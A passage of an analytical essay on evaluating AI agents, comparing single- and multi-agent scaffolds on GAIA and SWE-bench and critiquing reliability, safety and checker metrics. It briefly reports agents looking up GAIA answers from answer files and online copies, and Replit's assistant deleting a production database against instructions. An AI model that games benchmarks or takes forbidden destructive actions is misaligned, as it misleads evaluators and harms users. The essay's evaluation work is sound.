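How a scaffold handles the final answer also affects its score. *MiroFlow* (Su, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source scaffold for research tasks in which a second model, OpenAI's o3, rewrites the agent's answer in the format the task requires. The scaffold scored 73.9% on GAIA with this step and 59.6% without it. If only the multi-agent version of a system had such a step, it could score higher even if using multiple agents gave no benefit.

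The budget is harder to equalise, because systems matched on steps, tokens, money or time can still differ on the other three. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history, which the model receives again at every step. One agent taking 30 steps reads 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 465,000 tokens. Three agents taking 10 steps each in separate contexts read 3 × 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 165,000 tokens, plus any messages they exchange. Both systems take 30 steps, but the single agent reads nearly three times as much. Providers often charge less for repeated input, which narrows the difference in price. If the three agents work in parallel, they also finish sooner.

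Both scaffolds should also get the same number of attempts per question. Su and colleagues raised their GAIA score with Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 73.1% to 82.4% by merging the results of several independent agents. So if a multi-agent scaffold attempts each question three times and picks one answer, the single agent should also get three attempts and pick its answer the same way.

The single-agent and multi-agent versions should attempt the same tasks, which allows a paired analysis, and their developers should tune them equally well. Kim and colleagues gave every architecture identical task prompts so that differences in prompting would not affect the comparison. They acknowledge that prompts written for each architecture might have produced different results.

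### Why leaderboard entries can't isolate architecture

Many leading entries combine models from several companies. Su and colleagues list AgentOrchestra as scoring 82.4% on GAIA's validation set with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model for operating computers and others. JD.com's system uses Claude 4 and o4-mini. If such a system beats Claude alone, the other models may be better at some of the questions, the system may have made more attempts, or the agents may have worked well together. To separate these explanations, the developers would have to run the system with one model in every role and also run each model alone.

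The choice of model can outweigh the choice of architecture. JD.com's team raised its score from 68.3% to 75.2% by replacing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 4 Sonnet. When a system mixes models, their roles also matter. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult web-research questions, the system scored 37% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 led sub-agents running on the older Sonnet 3.7, and 42% with the roles reversed.

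Martinez and Franch found that no single architecture consistently achieved the best results on the SWE-bench leaderboards. Most of the top-scoring entries relied on proprietary models, above all Claude 4 Sonnet. The finding about architecture is good evidence that developers can reach the top with either one agent or several, but much weaker evidence that architecture makes no difference, because the entries also differ in model, budget and tuning. Developers also choose what to submit, so a multi-agent design that lowered performance may never have been submitted.

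### The arguments for and against more agents

An agent that reads forty web pages to answer one part of a question carries all that text into the next part. If a sub-agent reads the pages in its own context and returns two lines, the lead agent's context stays short. Sub-agents can also search in parallel. If each has a 40% chance of finding the right page, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of three finds it is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. The real gain is likely to be smaller, because copies of one model tend to fail on the same searches. A single agent can also search three times, though it takes longer.

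A reviewer can catch mistakes, but it can also reject correct work. Suppose an agent answers a share *p* of questions correctly. Review turns a share *f* of its wrong answers into right ones and a share *w* of its right answers into wrong ones. The accuracy after review is

*p*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

Review helps only if (1 − *p*)*f* is greater than *pw*, where *p* is the agent's success rate without review, *f* is the share of wrong answers the reviewer fixes, and *w* is the share of right answers it makes wrong. A better agent therefore needs a more accurate reviewer. For example, a reviewer with *f* = 30% and *w* = 5% raises a success rate of 50% to 62.5%, but lowers one of 90% to 88.5%.

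The main argument against using more agents is that they lose context when they pass work to each other. A single agent can see its whole history, whereas agents in a team have to compress what they know into messages. For example, one of GAIA's sample questions is about astronauts' time in space as of August 2023. If the lead agent asks a sub-agent for the astronauts' totals and leaves out the date, the sub-agent may return the current totals, and the final answer can be wrong even if the lead agent does everything else correctly. The risk grows with the number of handovers. If each one preserves everything important 97% of the time, five in a row do so only 86% of the time.

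Teams also tend to take more turns. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, a single agent took an average of 7.2 turns per task. A team of three sub-agents under a lead agent took 27.7, and a team whose sub-agents could also message each other directly took 44.3.

### A controlled experiment on GAIA

Starace compared three scaffolds using the same models and questions. Starace pre-registered the experiment, publishing the predictions and planned analysis before collecting data. Each of five models attempted GAIA's 139 validation questions at Levels 1 and 2 three times with each scaffold. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished without a technical error.

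The first scaffold is a single loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. The second uses the planner, actor and rater roles described earlier. In the third, the model writes a plan and then carries it out from a fresh prompt. The table gives accuracy at Level 2, counting runs that ended in a technical error as wrong. The figures in brackets exclude runs that hit one particular error in Anthropic's service.

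| Model | Single loop | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 42.6% (50.7%) | 22.5% (24.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 62.0% (74.4%) | 59.7% (71.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 69.8% (83.7%) | 65.5% (82.4%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

Starace's headline result is the rise from 56% to 84% for Opus 4.7. Starace had predicted that the three-role scaffold would beat the single loop at Level 2 but not at Level 1. At Level 2, it scored higher with all five models, but the lead was clear only for Claude models. With every run counted, the lead was 14.0 points for Opus (95% interval 6.2 to 22.1) and 11.2 for Haiku (2.3 to 20.2). Sonnet's interval just included zero, but its lead was clear when runs with the service error were excluded. The leads of 5.8 points for Gemini and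 1.6 for GPT-5.5 could easily be due to chance. At Level 1, the three-role scaffold had no clear lead with any model when every run was counted.

Another prediction was that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. If the runs with the service error are excluded, Opus, the strongest of the three Claude models, had the largest gap between scaffolds at Level 2. If those runs are counted as failures, Haiku had the largest gap.

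The 314 excluded runs all used Claude models in the second or third scaffold. The service error occurred when an agent tried to open a web page whose address was no longer in its context. The single loop used a different tool to read web pages and never hit the error.

Counting these runs as failures lowers the scores of the two structured scaffolds for what was largely a software fault. Leaving them out probably favours those scaffolds, because runs long enough to lose early text are likely to be on harder questions. For Opus with three roles, 43 of the 258 Level 2 runs are affected. Without the fault, its accuracy would be 69.8% if all 43 had still failed and 86.4% if all had succeeded. Its lead over the single loop is therefore between 14 and 31 points, before allowing for sampling error.

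A larger problem is that the single loop had different tools from the other two scaffolds. It came with a web browser that the model operated step by step, while the other two had a web search tool and a text editor. Starace had planned to give all three the same tools and acknowledges that comparisons with the single loop reflect differences in both structure and tools.

The results suggest that the tools, or perhaps planning alone, account for much of the gain. Opus and Sonnet scored nearly as well with a plan and no rater as they did with all three roles. Gemini and GPT-5.5 scored higher without the rater. If the rater were the main reason for the improvement over the single loop, removing it should have lowered scores more.

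Starace also found that the single loop recovered from mistakes less often. In Level 2 runs with at least one tool error, the single loop still reached a correct answer in an average of 38% of runs, compared with 57% for the three-role scaffold and 51% for plan-then-execute. The added structure could explain the difference, but so could the types of error, since an error in operating a browser may be harder to recover from than a failed search.

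The second and third scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them isolates the effect of structure much better than comparing either with the first. The table shows the three-role scaffold's lead over plan-then-execute in percentage points, with 95% intervals and all runs included.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +23.3 (13.8 to 32.7) | +20.2 (11.6 to 28.7) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 (−6.9 to 6.3) | +2.3 (−4.7 to 9.7) |
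| Claude Opus 4.7 | +5.7 (−0.6 to 12.6) | +4.3 (−1.6 to 10.5) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | −1.3 (−10.7 to 7.5) | −10.9 (−18.6 to −3.5) |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.6 (−6.3 to 5.7) | −4.3 (−8.9 to 0.8) |

Only Haiku, the weakest model, clearly did better with three roles. Gemini clearly did worse with them at Level 2, and the other differences are too small to interpret. Leaving out the runs with the service error reverses the sign of the difference for Opus at Level 1 but doesn't change which differences are clear.

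This pattern is consistent with how many mistakes there were to catch. Haiku made many, while Gemini with a plan was already right 86% of the time. To break even at that accuracy, a reviewer has to fix wrong answers at about six times the rate at which it spoils right ones. This may have been difficult for the rater, since the only tool mentioned in its prompt was one for submitting a verdict. Extra review also raised the cost of each correct Level 2 answer from Gemini, from about $0.23 with plan-then-execute to about $0.41 with three roles.

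This contrast shows whether a rater and repeated planning add anything to a single written plan. It doesn't compare one agent with several, because plan-then-execute also narrowly meets the definition of multi-agent used here. Testing whether several agents beat one would require rerunning the single loop with the other scaffolds' tools.

Starace also switched off every model's reasoning mode, contrary to the original plan, because costs in the pilot runs were unpredictable. A separate planning step lets a model reason before it acts, as its reasoning mode would. Planning may therefore help less when reasoning is on, as it normally is when people use these models.

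### Two GAIA systems in single- and multi-agent form

JD.com's team ran several versions of its own system on GAIA's 165 validation questions. The single agent had every tool except those for operating a browser. The multi-agent versions divided the work among specialised agents.

| Version | All levels | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 71.5% | 30.8% |
| Planner and searcher | 69.9% | 33.5% |
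| Planner, searcher and reasoner | 70.3% | 34.6% |
| Four agents, including a browser agent (first arrangement) | 52.7% | 26.9% |
| Four agents, including a browser agent (second arrangement) | 58.8% | 34.3% |
| Single agent and three-agent team, with a critic | 75.2% | 42.3% |

The single agent beat every team that did not include it. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* calls this surprising and argues that the teams were still significantly better on GAIA's Level 3. But that level has only 26 questions, and the three-agent team got nine right while the single agent got eight.

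The four-agent versions did much worse, but adding the browser agent also added the browser tools, so the team's results can't separate the effect of the extra agent from the effect of the tools.

The combined version ran both the single agent and the three-agent team, then had a critic model compare their trajectories and give the final answer. It got 124 questions right, six more than the single agent. By McNemar's test, a lead of six is significant at the 5% level only if the combined version got right every question that the single agent did, plus six more. If it gained seven questions and lost one, the lead would not be significant.

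The combined version also did at least twice the work. A fair control would be two runs of the single agent with the same critic choosing between them. The results don't include this control, so the six extra questions could come from teamwork or from a second attempt.

Su and colleagues made a closer comparison by running their MiroFlow scaffold with GPT-5 both as a single agent and as a main agent that delegated to specialised sub-agents. Scores are averages over three runs.

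| Benchmark | Tasks | Single agent | Multi-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA validation set | 165 | 74.8% | 71.9% |
| BrowseComp (hard-to-find facts on the web) | 200 | 63.9% | 68.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 200 | 40.6% | 42.0% |

Which scaffold scored higher depended on the benchmark. Su and colleagues suggest that GAIA's questions are strongly sequential, so an early mistake by one sub-agent spreads, while a single agent keeps a continuous line of reasoning. Finding an obscure fact on the web can benefit more from several searches at once. This explanation is plausible, but the scores differ by only about five questions on GAIA and about three on Humanity's Last Exam.

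The single agent's 2.9-point lead on GAIA probably isn't due to run-to-run chance alone. The multi-agent version's score had a standard deviation of 1.2 points between runs. If the single agent's score varied by a similar amount, the difference between two three-run averages would have a standard error of about 1 point, roughly a third of the lead. It is much less certain that the single agent would also score higher on other questions of this kind.

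Su and colleagues combined four copies of the system, which raised the score from the default 71.9% to 74.6%, or to 75.0% with varied prompts. A single agent had scored 74.8%, so the extra computing did little more than close the gap.

They also report that the multi-agent version needed fewer turns to approach its best score. But they applied the turn limit to each agent separately, so a limit of 20 gave the main agent 20 turns and each sub-agent another 20. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the multi-agent version needed less work overall.

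Even the "single agent" in these tests could call o3 for reasoning, Claude for images and Gemini for video, so the 74.8% isn't a score for GPT-5 working alone.

### SWE-bench under a supposedly equal budget

Kim and colleagues tested five architectures on six benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified but not GAIA. One architecture was a single agent, and the other four each had three working agents. In the independent design, the agents never communicate, and a final step joins their outputs. In the centralised design, a lead agent directs the others. In the decentralised design, the agents debate one another. The hybrid design combines a lead agent with direct messages between the workers. The table gives average success rates across eight or nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

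| Benchmark | Single agent | Best multi-agent design | Worst multi-agent design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% | about 56% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7% | about 21% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | 51.1% | 44.4% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% | 17.0% |

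The two extremes show when a team can help. For a financial question, the lead agent could assign one worker to the news, another to company filings and a third to the effects on operations, then combine their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent made a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and building the wall. The centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent did any necessary work.

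On SWE-bench Verified, all four multi-agent designs scored below the single agent on average, though mostly by very little. Each combination of model and design attempted the same 20 tasks, giving 160 attempts per design. The hybrid design's deficit of 1.1 points therefore amounts to about two attempts, while the independent design's amounts to about twelve. For any one model, the margin of error is around 20 points, so the study can't show which design suits a particular model.

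The paper describes all architectures as having the same token budget, averaging 4,800 tokens per attempt, but its other figures don't fit this. Multi-agent designs took 1.6 to 6.2 times as many turns as the single agent, and one passage describes these ratios as differences in token budgets. The single-agent and centralised designs had almost the same overall success rate (46.6% and 46.3%), so with equal token use they should also have had nearly the same number of successes per thousand tokens. The paper gives 67.7 for the single agent and 21.5 for the centralised design.

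If the teams used more tokens, the SWE-bench finding is stronger, because they failed to beat the single agent even with the extra tokens. The gain on Finance Agent would then be harder to interpret, because a single agent given as many tokens might also have improved.

Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb, that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. It comes from a regression in which performance changes with log(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of agents, at a rate of

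0.040 − 0.236 *P*

Here *P* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The predicted benefit of adding agents is zero at *P* = 0.040/0.236 = 0.17, or a success rate of about 45%. Current models solve far more than 45% of SWE-bench Verified on their own, so the rule would predict no benefit from adding agents there.

The evidence for an exact threshold is weak. The 95% interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which alone would put the crossing point anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The second coefficient is significant in the basic analysis (*p* = 0.004) but not after accounting for the data coming from only six benchmarks (*p* = 0.105). The paper calls this saturation effect its most robust finding, but it relies on the term for the single agent's success rate by itself, which shows only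 that performance is generally higher where a single agent does well.

Kim and colleagues also report that the rule held for 15 of 16 pairings of a model with SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench. Chance could produce some of this agreement. On 20 tasks, a model that gets lucky as a single agent is more likely to score above 45% and will then tend to do worse in the next test, whatever the architecture, while the reverse is true of an unlucky model.

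The full regression correctly predicted the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations. For three newer models that the researchers tested on BrowseComp-Plus, it predicted that the hybrid design would do best, but another design did better each time. In those tests, the best team design raised Gemini 3.0 Pro from 36% to 50%, but GPT-5.2 only from 45% to 48%. In Starace's experiment, by contrast, Claude models had gained clearly and Gemini had not. A finding that one company's models work well in teams may therefore not carry over to other tasks or designs.

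### What a final score hides about coordination

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) identified 14 kinds of failure in multi-agent systems. Kim and colleagues summarise these as specification failures, misalignment between agents and verification failures. The astronaut question can illustrate each category. A specification failure would occur if the scaffold never made clear which agent decides that the work is finished, and the team stopped after identifying the astronaut. Misalignment would occur if a searcher reported the right astronaut group and the lead agent ignored the message. A verification failure would occur if a reviewer accepted an answer in hours when the question asks for minutes.

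All three attempts score zero on GAIA, although a developer would need to fix each one differently. A correct answer can also hide coordination failures. On SWE-bench, a reviewer agent might reject a good patch twice before accepting it unchanged, and outside the trajectory this would show up only as a higher cost.

Multi-agent systems with similar success rates can differ widely in how often their coordination fails. Across their six benchmarks, Kim and colleagues found success rates of 46.3% for the centralised design and 45.2% for the hybrid. But they recorded coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicts over who does what, at a rate of 1.8% in the centralised design and 12.4% in the hybrid. The centralised design also omitted necessary context less often than single agents did, at a rate of 8.3% compared with 15.8% to 25.2%. So a lead agent that gathers the other agents'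 findings can sometimes reduce the loss of context that critics of multi-agent systems expect.

Measures taken from trajectories can also be misread. Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a lead agent. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the trajectories, and are not ratios of failed tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the independent design failed 55.6% of tasks and the single agent 47.8%, a ratio of about 1.2.

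Gaia2, the successor to GAIA, tests collaboration directly. In some of its scenarios, other agents control apps such as email, and the main agent has to send them requests because it can't use the apps itself. An agent that leaves an important detail out of a request can fail the task even if it could have operated the app itself. But the benchmark supplies these other agents, so the result reflects how well an agent works with unfamiliar partners. Developers who want to know how well the roles inside their own scaffold work together still have to read the messages those roles exchange.

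## Reliability: what a success rate says about failures

Suppose two agents each have an 80% success rate. A steady agent solves the same 80 of 100 tasks on every run and always fails the other 20, while an erratic agent has an 80% chance of solving each task on each attempt. If both attempt every task three times, the steady agent succeeds all three times on 80% of tasks and the erratic agent on about 51% (0.8³).

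An insurance office that handles the same few kinds of form every day would prefer the steady agent, because after a few weeks the staff would know which forms it gets wrong and could do those by hand. A programmer whose tests show immediately whether a repair works would prefer the erratic agent. It needs only 1.25 attempts per bug on average, while the steady agent would fail on a fifth of the bugs no matter how many times it tried.

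Someone who runs each job once and can't check the result gets a wrong result 20% of the time from either agent. Running each job twice helps only with the erratic agent. On 32% of its tasks, one run succeeds and the other fails, so differing results can serve as a warning. Both runs fail on only 4%. The steady agent repeats its failures, so a second run gives no warning. Real agents fall between these extremes, as the 60,000 SWE-bench attempts described earlier showed.

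### Princeton's four dimensions

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The four dimensions come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where an average success rate is not enough to certify a system. The paper tests 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026 on GAIA's 165 validation questions and on 26 airline tasks from TAU-bench. On GAIA, each model ran in the HAL Generalist Agent and attempted every question five times.

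Consistency means that repeated runs turn out alike. If a share *p̂* of the five attempts at a question succeed, the outcome consistency for that question is

(2*p̂* − 1)²

This score is 1 when all five attempts succeed or all five fail, 0.36 when four succeed, and 0.04 when three do. The steady agent would score 1, and the erratic one would average 0.49. An earlier version of the formula gave zero to every question with mixed results, and Rabanser and colleagues corrected it after readers pointed this out. The full consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, to the similarity of the agent's actions and their order, and to the similarity of its costs.

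Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. The changes are reworded questions, tool failures, and altered formats, such as a different way of writing dates. GPT-4o reworded each question as a hurried person might type it, with abbreviations and typos but the same meaning.

For predictability, the agent rates its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100 after it has finished. If *c* is that confidence as a fraction and *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the predictability score is

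1 − average of (*c* − *y*)²

An agent that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is well calibrated, but its ratings don't help identify the wrong answers. It would score 0.84, while an agent that reported 100% for every right answer and 0% for every wrong one would score 1.

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability to get an overall reliability score. They report safety separately because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

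### Accuracy and reliability across 15 agents

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability, and barely any on GAIA. According to the project's website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models before them. The site's page of GAIA results, *Benchmark*, lists scores for all 15 agents, five of which are in this table.

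| Agent | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reliability | 68.5% | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Highest accuracy | 79.2% | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Second-lowest accuracy | 25.7% | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Lowest accuracy | 12.9% | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.69 |

An agent that gets a quarter of the questions right has a higher reliability score than GPT-5.5, which gets nearly two thirds right. "Reliable" here means that an agent behaves repeatably and predictably, which it can do while usually failing. The least accurate agent has an outcome consistency of 0.84, the same as the most accurate one, because it fails most questions every time.

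With five attempts per question, even an outcome consistency of 0.84 means that between 17% and 25% of the questions had both successes and failures. For GPT-5.5, which scored 0.60, the share was between 42% and 62%. On those questions, a user can't tell from one success whether the next attempt will succeed.

The scores also depend on the tasks. According to Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, the model's consistency was 0.84 on TAU-bench and 0.61 on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that TAU-bench's more structured tasks leave less room for runs to differ. They used only one scaffold per benchmark and left multi-agent reliability to future research, so their results don't show whether a team of agents would be more consistent than a single agent.

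Before the final experiments, the project blocked three ways agents could find GAIA's answers. Each task's folder had contained a file with the correct answer, the paths of attached files had named the benchmark, and agents had gone directly to online copies of the validation set. Earlier GAIA results from the same scaffold may therefore include answers that agents looked up.

### Do other metrics and weights change the result?

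Rabanser and colleagues chose their metrics before running the experiments, so they could not pick the ones that fitted their conclusion. How to weight those metrics is still a matter of judgement. An agent's consistency in getting the same result each time is probably the first thing most people would mean by reliability, but it makes up only a ninth of the overall score. An outside review on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, criticises the lack of guidance on choosing weights for a particular use.

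Dropping the parts about similar actions and similar costs changes little. The 15 agents' reliability scores would range from about 0.71 to 0.87 instead of 0.69 to 0.85. The weight on consistency matters more for some comparisons. If it fell from a third to less than about a fifth, with the rest split equally between predictability and robustness, GPT-5.5 would overtake the agent with 25.7% accuracy.

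Across the 15 agents, accuracy correlates at 0.76 with the overall reliability score, so more accurate agents tend to be more reliable. But an agent that is ten points more accurate scores only about 0.02 higher on reliability, on average. Accuracy correlates at 0.77 with predictability, 0.39 with robustness and 0.32 with consistency, and with so few agents the last two could be chance. Giving predictability more weight in the overall score would make reliability appear to keep pace with accuracy better.

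Part of the link with predictability is built into the formula. An agent that always claims 100% confidence gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy, so it would raise that score by answering more questions correctly. A stricter test compares the agent's confidence ratings with a constant rating equal to its accuracy. The most accurate agent scored 0.80, but it would have scored 0.84 if it had reported 79% confidence on every question. Only two of the 15 agents clearly beat their constant rating. One was GPT-5.5, which was unusually good at judging its own answers despite its poor consistency score.

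The accuracy and reliability scales are also hard to compare. The least accurate agent has a reliability score of 0.69, which leaves little room for improvement. Between that agent and the most reliable one, the share of wrong answers falls by 64%, and the gap to a perfect reliability score falls by 52%. Measured this way, reliability doesn't lag so far behind accuracy. However, this compares agents of different strengths, not older models with newer ones.

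Robustness to tool failures may look better than it is. Rabanser and colleagues inject a fault into 20% of tool calls and find that most agents cope almost perfectly. In the pseudocode they publish, however, the test program itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. The share of calls that end in an error the agent has to deal with is then

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1%

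An agent that makes 25 calls would hit an error in only about four runs out of ten. A real website can stay down for an hour, and this test provides little evidence of how an agent would respond to that.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but note that current agents are far from perfect. In *New Paper*, an essay on the project, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that unattended agents in high-stakes work would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped being a separate concern. They concede that a straight-line projection of current progress reaches 100% reliability in three years, but they expect each further reduction in failures to be as hard as the one before.

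### Safety scores on questions that allow little harm

To score safety, GPT-4o reads the agent's trajectory and checks it against a list of rules. On GAIA, an agent breaks a rule if it reveals passwords or unrelated personal information, states something false as fact, or runs harmful code. Each violation has a severity weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and only the worst violation in each task counts. The score is

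1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity in those tasks)

An agent that broke a rule in 2% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, would score 0.99. So would an agent that posted someone's password online in one task out of 165 and did nothing else wrong.

All 15 agents score 0.99 or 1.00 on GAIA. For the least accurate agent, which answers 87% of the questions wrongly, this means GPT-4o found violations in only about 1% of tasks. Stating something false as fact counts as a violation, so the agent may have admitted failure in most of the tasks it got wrong. GPT-4o may also have overlooked false answers, since the published instructions give it the trajectory and the rules but not the correct answer. The PREreview review points out more generally that nobody has established how reliable the judge is.

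GAIA's lookup tasks also give an agent few chances to do damage. TAU-bench agents can issue refunds and change bookings, and their safety scores vary much more than on GAIA. The lowest average safety score across the two benchmarks is 0.77, which implies about 0.55 on TAU-bench alone.

Rabanser and colleagues cite an incident in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to. They argue that their metrics could have revealed the weakness before release, but they didn't use them to test the assistant. GAIA would not have been a suitable test, because its tasks contain no production database.

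### What a clean record can rule out

A failure that happens once in a thousand tasks will probably not appear in a benchmark of 300. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

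The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 165 (GAIA validation set) | 1.8% |
| 300 (roughly the GAIA test set) | 1% |
| 500 (SWE-bench Verified) | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

Even a perfect score on 300 questions is therefore compatible with a failure rate of 1%. A company that gave such an agent 1,000 jobs a day could see ten failures a day. Showing that an agent meets the essay's standard for high-stakes work would take between 3,000 and 300,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, so showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000.

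The same bound applies to harmful actions only if someone would notice them. If a judge catches half of violations, a clean record over 300 tasks puts the upper limit on the violation rate at about 2%, because the judge would have missed half of any that occurred.

Repeated runs of the same 300 questions don't count toward the 3,000 trials, just as they don't count as extra tasks when calculating a margin of error. An agent that gets the same result every time it runs a given question could pass all 300 ten times and still fail one in every hundred new questions.

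### Why test tasks are not a sample of real use

The 3/*n* bound assumes that the trials are a random sample of the work the agent will do. An airline could come close to this by drawing 3,000 customer requests at random from last month's records. GAIA, by contrast, includes only questions with one short, stable answer, and SWE-bench includes only bugs that someone had already described, fixed and written a test for. An office worker might ask an agent whether a supplier is trustworthy, but that question would not be in GAIA because it has no single short answer.

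Suppose 90% of a company's requests resemble GAIA questions and 10% are open-ended. A clean benchmark run shows that the agent fails on at most 1% of the first group, but it does not measure failures in the second. If the agent fails on 20% of the open-ended requests, its overall failure rate could be as high as 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%, nearly three times the 1% bound.

Collecting more tasks doesn't fully solve the problem. Reliability engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues explain that this definition requires a clear definition of failure, a known mix of demands and a fixed range of operating conditions, and that agents have none of these yet. An agent can reach the right result unsafely, people can ask it for almost anything, and the websites and software it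 uses keep changing. People may also give an agent riskier jobs once it has done well on easy ones, so its record comes from easier work than its future tasks.

Failures also have different consequences in a benchmark and in real use. A bad patch means one failed task in a SWE-bench run, but in a company's live system it might stop customers from paying. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful when a person reviews its work, but unacceptable when it works alone. They advise companies to build their own tests for the setting where they plan to use an agent.

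### Ten steps in a row

If a job has ten steps that all have to succeed, and each succeeds 93% of the time independently of the others, the whole job succeeds with probability

0.93<sup>10</sup> = 48%

For a ten-step job to succeed 90% of the time, each step would need to succeed about 99% of the time. This matters for companies that chain agents together, with one agent's output becoming the next one's input. The leading GAIA entry's score of 93% already covers all the steps within each question, so the calculation applies to a longer job made up of ten tasks of that difficulty, not to a single GAIA question.

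The 48% figure assumes that steps fail independently and that no agent repairs a mistake. If the same jobs are hard at every step, failures are concentrated in those jobs and more of the others finish without any. In the extreme case, all ten steps fail on the same 7% of jobs and the whole chain succeeds 93% of the time. If the failures never coincide, each step spoils a different 7% of jobs and only 30% succeed. If failures are independent but later agents notice and correct half of the mistakes, each step effectively succeeds 96.5% of the time and the ten-step chain succeeds 70% of the time.

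To repair another agent's error, an agent has to question what it receives. Rabanser and colleagues warn that when agents use each other's outputs, one agent can accept as fact something another made up. If a research agent reports a company's revenue in the wrong currency, an analyst agent can calculate the growth rate correctly from that figure and a writing agent can describe it well, but neither has a reason to check the original accounts.

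### Checkers that share the worker's mistakes

Adding a checker seems to solve much of this. If a worker agent makes a mistake in 10% of tasks and a checker misses 10% of mistakes, only 1% of tasks end with an unnoticed mistake. That holds if the checker is equally likely to miss any of the worker's mistakes. But suppose a share *s* of the mistakes come from a misunderstanding that the checker has too, so that it never catches them. With a worker error rate *e* and a miss rate *m* on the other mistakes, the share of tasks with an unnoticed mistake is

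*e*[*s* + (1 − *s*)*m*]

| Share of mistakes the checker has in common with the worker | Tasks with an unnoticed mistake |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| 30% | 3.7% |
| 60% | 6.4% |
| All | 10% |

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions in two public collections. In one, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. In the other, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

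Choosing a checker from another company helps less than one might expect. In the collection of 71 models, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about two percentage points more often than other pairs, after allowing for accuracy. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Some of that agreement may come from faulty answer keys, because two models that both answer a question correctly are counted as sharing an error if the key is wrong.

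Kim, Garg and colleagues also used models as judges, treating each judge's own answer as correct. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also marked down stronger models for correct answers that differed from its own.

Voting has the same weakness. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions among more than 12,000 that all 37 models got wrong, so no vote among them could have produced the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but voting gives no way to identify which one. The comparison is somewhat unfair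 to voting, because the 15 included weaker models and the best one was known only after the test.

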